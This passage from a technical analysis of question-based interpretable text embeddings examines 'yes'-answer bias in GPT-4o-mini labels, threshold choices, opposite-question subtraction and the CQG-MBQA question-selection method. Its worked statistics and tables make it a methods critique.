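| Neutral threshold | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Threshold matched to the base rate | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Opposite answer subtracted | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Opposite answer subtracted, then column average | 0.57 | 0 | 0.32 |
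| "Yes" kept only if the opposite gets "no" | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.52 |

**Subtracting the column average** r, or centring, replaces each 1 with 1 − r and each 0 with −r. Unrelated texts then have an expected cosine of zero, and a constant column becomes all zeros. A shared "yes" also counts for more when "yes" is rare in that column. But centring doesn't remove the false alarms, so the correlation with the truth doesn't change. For texts with the same properties, the expected cosine after centring equals the square of that correlation, which is 0.13 here and would be 0.61 for the column with few errors. Centring doesn't need labels, scores or extra calls, and it doesn't change the predictions of an ordinary regression with an intercept.

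**A threshold for each question** changes which texts get a "yes". A neutral threshold, halfway between the average scores of texts with and without the property, gives a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10. Answering "yes" only for the 10% of texts with the highest scores lowers them to 0.75 and 0.03. This treatment brings the column closer to the truth than any other in the table, but the researcher has to know the base rate of every property.

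Finding neutral thresholds requires labels, and labelling 100 texts for each of 674 questions would take 67,400 judgments. Calibrating with the average score of unlabelled texts would not help. It moves the yes-rate toward one half, and the biased column's yes-rate is already 46%, so almost none of its answers would change.

A single threshold for all questions is easier to set but cannot correct columns that are biased by different amounts. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, varied such a threshold for small models trained on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Performance peaked at a threshold of about 0.3 in all three tasks: rating similarity, grouping texts and finding documents. The number of "yes" answers that two texts shared fell steadily as the threshold rose.

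So a threshold below 0.5, which produces more "yes" answers, gave better results. This seems to contradict the derivation, but many texts that scored 0.3 may have had the property. When a property is rare, a high threshold also leaves so few 1s that two related texts may share none. Oda and colleagues warn that if the threshold is too low, people reading the embedding may disagree with many of its "yes" answers. The threshold that works best for a task may therefore not be the one that gives the most accurate answers.

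**Subtracting the answer to the opposite question** gives +1 when the model answers "yes" to the original question and "no" to its opposite, −1 for the reverse, and 0 when both answers are the same. Under the table's assumption that the excess of "yes" answers comes from a preference that affects both questions equally, this raises the correlation with the truth from 0.36 to 0.57. Unrelated texts still have a cosine of 0.37, because most texts lack most properties and so share many −1s. Centring the differences removes this baseline.

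For a rare property, keeping a "yes" only when the opposite question gets a "no" works better. This lowers the hit rate to 0.60 but also lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.01, and the embedding still consists of 1s and 0s. If the scores are available, subtracting the opposite question's score from the original question's score and thresholding at zero gives the same result as the neutral threshold, without any labels.

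None of this helps if the false alarms come from a loose reading of the question, for example if "about math research" is taken to include chemistry. The opposite question then adds no information, and the correlation with the truth stays at 0.36. A higher threshold can still work if the model gives real math papers higher scores than chemistry papers. Otherwise the researcher has to reword the question, for example by stating that research that only uses math doesn't count. Benara and colleagues attributed the poor results partly to the lack of prompts written for each task.

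Asking the opposite question handles bias that varies from text to text better than the other treatments do. Centring and thresholds apply the same correction to every text in a column, so if the bias grows with length, long texts would still get too many "yes" answers and short ones too few. Both questions in an opposite pair concern the same text, so a preference that depends on its length or topic should raise both "yes" scores together. Subtracting one score from the other then removes that preference for each text separately. With written answers, subtracting removes only part of it.

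## Choosing questions by contrasting groups of texts

Sun and colleagues looked for better questions rather than correcting the answers to poor ones. Their method, CQG-MBQA (posted in 2024, published in 2025), combines Contrastive Question Generation, which produces the questions, with Multi-task Binary Question Answering, a small trained model that answers them. Benara and colleagues had shown a model sample texts and asked it to write questions. Sun and colleagues objected that questions written this way are often too generic, and that many of them get "yes" for nearly every text.

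"Contrastive" here means that the method looks for questions that get "yes" for one group of texts and "no" for the others. It does not pair a question with its opposite, so it cannot cancel a preference for "yes" as an opposite pair can.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, one group contains whales and dolphins, and the other three contain sharks and rays, giraffes and deer, and eagles and hawks. Sharks also live in water and giraffes are also mammals, so neither property alone distinguishes the first group. The question "Does the animal use echolocation to navigate and hunt?" does distinguish it. The answer is also yes for bats, which are in none of the groups, so the question can be useful for texts that weren't used to write it.

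### From clusters to questions

Sun and colleagues started with 6.8 million varied texts. They turned each one into a list of numbers with an existing embedding model, UAE-Large-V1, and used k-means clustering to sort the texts into 5,000 groups with similar numbers. A cluster holds about 1,360 texts on average. For each cluster, they showed GPT-4o-mini 42 texts:

| Type of text | Number | Source |
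|---|---|---|
| Positive | 6 | The cluster itself |
| Hard negative | 18 | The three nearest clusters |
| Easy negative | 18 | The remaining clusters |

The model was prompted to write ten simple questions whose answer would be "yes" for every positive text and "no" for every negative one. The prompt also discouraged "and" and "or". Without that instruction, the model tended to join two conditions instead of finding a deeper difference between the groups.

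Ten questions for each of 5,000 clusters makes about 50,000 candidates. To choose among them, GPT-4o-mini answered each question for ten sampled texts, called probes: five from the question's own cluster, three from neighboring clusters and two from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues then scored each question:

quality = share of "yes" among the positive probes − share of "yes" among the negative probes

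They kept at most four questions per cluster, starting with the highest scores, and removed near-duplicates. This left 9,614 questions. Writing and probing them cost less than five dollars.

### What the quality score cancels

Suppose a preference for "yes" adds the same amount b to both shares. With y₊ for the share among positive probes and y₋ for the share among negative ones, the quality is

(y₊ + b) − (y₋ + b) = y₊ − y₋

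The preference cancels, but only while both shares have room to rise. Neither can exceed 1, so a strong preference saturates the score, as in this invented example:

| Added preference | "Yes" among positives | "Yes" among negatives | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

A question that gets "yes" for every probe scores zero and ranks near the bottom. This helps with the original complaint, because a column of identical answers is useless whether they are right or wrong. But the method may discard a good question because GPT-4o-mini's answers to it are strongly biased.

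A moderate bias can go undetected. The question in the second row gets "yes" for 30% of the negative texts instead of 10%, but its quality is unchanged. The score affects only which questions are kept, so the answers to those questions still contain whatever bias the model has.

A model's preference for "yes" or "no" may not add equal amounts to both shares. If it shifts a threshold, as in signal detection theory, it affects doubtful cases more than clear ones. For a question with shares of 0.90 and 0.10, moving the threshold one standard deviation toward "yes" changes the shares to 0.99 and 0.39, and the quality score falls from 0.80 to 0.60. An equal shift toward "no" also gives 0.60. In that case, a bias in either direction lowers the score, but a low score could also come from a vague question.

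### The limits of ten probes

With five probes on each side, the quality can take only 11 values, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.2. Ties must be common among the ten candidates for a cluster, and many of the rankings depend on luck. A question that would get "yes" for 20% of negative texts has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of getting no "yes" in five negative probes. When all five get "no", the true rate of "yes" on negative texts could plausibly be as high as 45%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval.

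Three of the five negative probes come from neighboring clusters, which make up a tiny part of the collection. A question can therefore score fairly high by separating a cluster from its neighbors, even if the answer is "yes" for almost all other texts.

This may explain an odd question in later work by some of the same researchers. *QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists the questions that CQG-MBQA scored highest for a short text about a lung cancer patient with chest pain. One is "Is the article devoid of promoting extreme diets or quick fixes?" The correct answer is "yes", as it is for almost any text that isn't about dieting.

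Suppose this question came from a cluster of sober medical articles whose neighbors promoted diets. The five positive probes would get "yes" and the three hard negatives "no", but the two easy negatives, perhaps about football and tax law, would also get "yes". The quality would be 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, which could be enough to rank among the best four. The prompt encourages such wordings because it requires questions whose answer is "yes" for the cluster. If the neighbors have a feature that the cluster lacks, the model has to ask whether that feature is absent.

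### Comparison with QA-Emb-style questions

For comparison, Sun and colleagues generated questions in the style of QA-Emb. They adapted the most general of Benara and colleagues' six prompts and ran it on GPT-4o-mini 5,000 times, each time with 42 randomly chosen texts. Removing near-duplicates left 10,654 questions. GPT-4o-mini answered both sets of questions for a sample of texts, and its answers were the labels for training and testing the small model.

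| Measure | QA-Emb style | CQG-MBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 10,654 | 9,614 |
| "Yes" among the test labels | 16.8% | 11.7% |
| Questions with "yes" for both texts in a pair | 1,467 (13.8%) | 449 (4.7%) |
| Rating similarity | 65.20 | 77.60 |
| Grouping texts | 29.02 | 35.48 |
| Finding documents | 19.08 | 32.78 |

The similarity score is the rank correlation between the cosine similarity of two texts' embeddings and human ratings of the same pair, multiplied by 100 and averaged over seven collections. Sun and colleagues call the number of questions answered "yes" for both texts the cognitive load, since a person has to read those questions to learn why the texts count as similar. CQG-MBQA cut this number by more than two thirds and improved performance on all three tasks.

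If 16.8% of all labels were "yes", at most about one in six QA-Emb-style questions could have got "yes" every time. But even a few such questions raise the cosine similarity of every pair of texts.

The 11.7% is hard to reconcile with Sun and colleagues' description of their sampling. For each question, they labeled 500 texts from its own cluster, 300 from nearby clusters and 200 from the whole collection. If the questions worked as intended, most of the 500 would get a "yes", and the overall share would be close to half. But an overall share of 11.7% means that at most 23% of the texts from the cluster got a "yes", even if no others did. Either the questions fit far fewer texts than intended, or the sampling differed from the description. Tang and colleagues took 300 texts from the cluster and 500 from its neighbors when they trained a similar model. That split would raise the limit only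 to 39%.

Sun and colleagues also tested which parts of the method matter, by leaving them out one at a time:

| Version | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 77.60 |
| No negative texts in the prompt | 76.57 |
| No easy negatives | 76.26 |
| No probing | 76.01 |
| No hard negatives | 75.26 |
| QA-Emb-style questions | 65.20 |

These figures come from the paper's table; its text swaps the figures for hard and easy negatives. No single omission lowered the score by more than 2.4 points, while the QA-Emb-style questions scored 12.4 points lower. The version without negative texts kept over 90% of the advantage, although its prompt showed only texts from one cluster and asked for questions that would be answered "no" for "general articles". Most of the gain may therefore come from writing questions about a small group of similar texts, with the explicit contrast adding little. Sun and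 colleagues did not remove the negative texts and the probing together, so the combined effect of the contrasts could be larger.

Having a model pick the best QA-Emb-style questions didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini kept the 870 it judged best out of 10,654, the similarity score fell slightly to 63.71, and the share of questions with "yes" for both texts rose from 13.8% to 14.7%. One selection criterion was that a question be general enough to apply to various texts, which favors questions that get "yes" too often. The small drop in score also suggests that the discarded questions had added very little.

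### Why fewer "yes" answers do not mean less bias

CQG-MBQA changed how often "yes" is the correct answer, so a lower yes-rate is not evidence of a smaller bias. For example, fewer animals use echolocation than live in water, so even an unbiased model would say "yes" less often when asked about echolocation. GPT-4o-mini labeled both sets of questions, so if it is biased toward "yes", both sets of labels have that bias.

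Nobody checked those labels against the texts. The small model's 96% accuracy is its rate of agreement with GPT-4o-mini, whose own accuracy is unknown. GPT-4o-mini also answered up to 20 questions in a single prompt, so an early answer could have influenced later ones.

Specific questions also concern rarer properties, so the same rate of false alarms makes a larger share of the "yes" answers wrong. If only the 1,360 texts in one cluster have a property, and a model answers "yes" for all of them and for 1% of the other texts, about 98% of the "yes" answers in the column will be false.

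The scores on the three tasks don't settle the matter either, because a high score reflects the quality of the embeddings as well as the questions and answers. Replacing the embedding model, UAE-Large-V1, with one of two alternatives lowered the similarity score from 77.60 to 72.18 or 70.39. This doesn't explain the gap between the two sets of questions in the main comparison, since both used the same embedding model.

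### How the trained model adds "yes" answers

Sun and colleagues trained a small model to answer the questions because they estimated that answering 10,000 questions about 8.8 million texts would cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini and $41 with the small model. The small model passes a text's UAE-Large-V1 embedding through a separate tiny network for each question. Each network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the answer is "yes" if the number is above 0.5.

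Training adjusts the networks to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. Sun and colleagues used PyTorch's *BCEWithLogitsLoss*, a standard function from a software library for neural networks, which lets the user multiply the loss for "yes" labels by a weight w. Let p be the probability that GPT-4o-mini answers "yes" to a question about a certain kind of text. The average loss for that kind of text is

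loss = −w × p × log(s) − (1 − p) × log(1 − s)

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

w × p / s = (1 − p) / (1 − s)

Solving for s gives w × p / (w × p + 1 − p), the same formula as for the QA-Emb-style questions. The small model therefore answers "yes" whenever p is above 1 / (1 + w). For the CQG-MBQA questions, w was 7.51, so the threshold is about 0.12, compared with 0.17 for the QA-Emb-style questions and 0.5 without weighting. If GPT-4o-mini answers "yes" to 20% of texts of a certain kind, a small model that cannot tell those texts apart will output about 0.65 and answer "yes" to all of them.

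As with the QA-Emb-style questions, the weight matches the ratio of "no" to "yes" labels (846,089 to 112,645 in the test set), but Sun and colleagues describe the reverse ratio, which would be 0.13. PyTorch also recommends dividing negatives by positives, so 100 positive and 300 negative examples would give a weight of 3. With a weight of 0.13, the threshold would have been 0.88, and the small model would probably have answered "yes" too rarely.

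The published test results point the other way. The small model's precision was 0.74, meaning that GPT-4o-mini had also said "yes" in 74% of the cases where the small model did. Its recall, which is another name for the hit rate, was 0.97. These figures imply approximately the following counts:

| | GPT-4o-mini "yes" | GPT-4o-mini "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model "yes" | 109,300 | 38,400 | 147,700 |
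| Small model "no" | 3,400 | 807,700 | 811,100 |

The ratio of recall to precision is 0.97 / 0.74 = 1.31, so the small model gave about 31% more "yes" answers than the labels contain. For the QA-Emb-style questions, the ratio is 0.94 / 0.72, which is also 1.31. Since the small model inflated the number of "yes" answers by the same proportion for both sets of questions, this error cannot explain why CQG-MBQA had fewer of them.

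By signal detection theory, the small model has almost no bias. Its hit rate is 0.97 and its false-alarm rate is about 0.045, which gives a criterion of −0.09, close to neutral. The excess of "yes" answers arises because "no" labels are much more common, so false alarms add 38,400 "yes" answers while misses remove only 3,400. This follows from the choice of weight. When w is the ratio of "no" to "yes" labels, 1 / (1 + w) is the share of "yes" labels, so training treats the two answers as if they were equally common.

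That balance holds only on average, since Sun and colleagues report one weight for all the questions. A threshold of 0.12 leans strongly toward "yes" for a question that GPT-4o-mini answers "yes" half the time, but by the neutral standard it leans toward "no" for a question that the model answers "yes" 1% of the time. The questions that already get many "yes" answers, such as the one about extreme diets, therefore come closest to a column of 1s.

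A researcher can undo the weighting without retraining by raising the output threshold from 0.5 to w / (1 + w), or 0.88, which brings the threshold for p back to 0.5. Sun and colleagues found that higher thresholds reduced the number of shared "yes" answers but also lowered the similarity score, so matching GPT-4o-mini's answers more closely could make the embedding less useful for comparing texts.

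### Broad and specific questions in a hierarchy

Even 449 shared "yes" answers are too many for a person to read. In 2026, Oda and colleagues extended the method so that broad questions could replace specific ones. They divided the texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeated the split twice more. They generated and filtered questions at every level, using the same ten-probe score.

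| Level | Clusters | Questions | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 213 | 66.94 |
| 2 | 200 | 861 | 74.28 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,462 | 78.77 |
| 4 | 4,996 | 13,914 | 79.27 |
| CQG-MBQA, rebuilt | 5,000 | 16,419 | 79.28 |

These scores use a threshold of 0.5. The third level scored within about half a point of the fourth with a quarter as many questions. The 213 questions at the first level scored slightly higher than Sun and colleagues' 10,654 QA-Emb-style questions, although the two teams trained their answering models differently. The rebuilt CQG-MBQA scored 1.7 points higher than the original. In Sun and colleagues' test, leaving out parts of the method changed the score by about as much, so those small differences may not be reliable.

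To shorten the list a person has to read, Oda and colleagues linked each question to a broader one at the level above. A language model turned both questions into statements, and another model estimated whether the specific statement implied the broad one. By this estimate, more than 67% of the links held for many pairs of levels.

The remaining links can create "yes" answers that no model gave. In one example, a question about whether the information relates to health or medical conditions leads to the broader question "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" An article about the cost of health insurance could correctly get a "yes" to the first question, and a reader who saw only the second would wrongly think the article discusses physical or anatomical concepts.

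The same example contains doubtful answers even before this replacement. One of its two texts is a search query, "what level is blood pressure too low". The trained model answered "yes" when asked whether this text was likely to be used in academic settings and whether it clearly intended to explain a concept. Most people would probably say "no" to both. These answers used a threshold of 0.5. The model performed best at 0.3, where it would answer "yes" even more readily, so Oda and colleagues' warning about low thresholds seems well founded.

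The threshold of 0.3 that worked best for Oda and colleagues doesn't transfer directly to Sun and colleagues' model. In a model trained without weighting, an output of 0.3 means that GPT-4o-mini would answer "yes" about 30% of the time. With a weight of 7.51, the same output means about 5%. Oda and colleagues don't state whether they used a weight, so their result supports a low threshold but doesn't show how low it should be.

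The best threshold also depends on how specific the questions are. Oda and colleagues compared equal numbers of questions from different levels. At a threshold of 0.3, the levels did about equally well. At 0.7, the broad questions did better, because the specific ones got "no" for almost every text.

Their example also includes a negatively worded question: "Is there an absence of alarming or unsafe conditions in the description?" The model answered "yes" for the search query and "no" for the other text, which describes fainting and dangerous falls. Both answers are reasonable, but the wording affects the similarity between texts. If 2% of texts describe something alarming, two unrelated texts share a "yes" in only 0.04% of cases when the question asks about its presence, but in 96% of cases when it asks about its absence. Each shared "yes" raises their cosine similarity. Rewording such questions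 so that "yes" is the rarer answer would remove this effect without changing the information in the column.

### Giving every text the same number of "yes" answers

Tang and colleagues developed a version for medical texts that doesn't use a trained answering model. It compares the embedding of a text with those of 8,855 questions and records a 1 for each of the 256 most similar questions. Every text therefore has a yes-rate of 2.9%, so a long text cannot have more 1s than a short one.

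On 100 pairs of biomedical sentences, this raised the similarity score from 61.88, with a trained answering model, to 75.60. Choosing the 256 questions to overlap less raised it further, to 79.66. CQG-MBQA scored 54.97 on the same pairs.

But a 1 in this embedding means only that the question and the text are about similar things. For the patient with lung cancer and chest pain, one of the three highest-scoring questions was whether there was evidence of a bacterial infection of the heart. The embedding has a 1 for this question, even though the text mentions no infection and the correct answer is "no".
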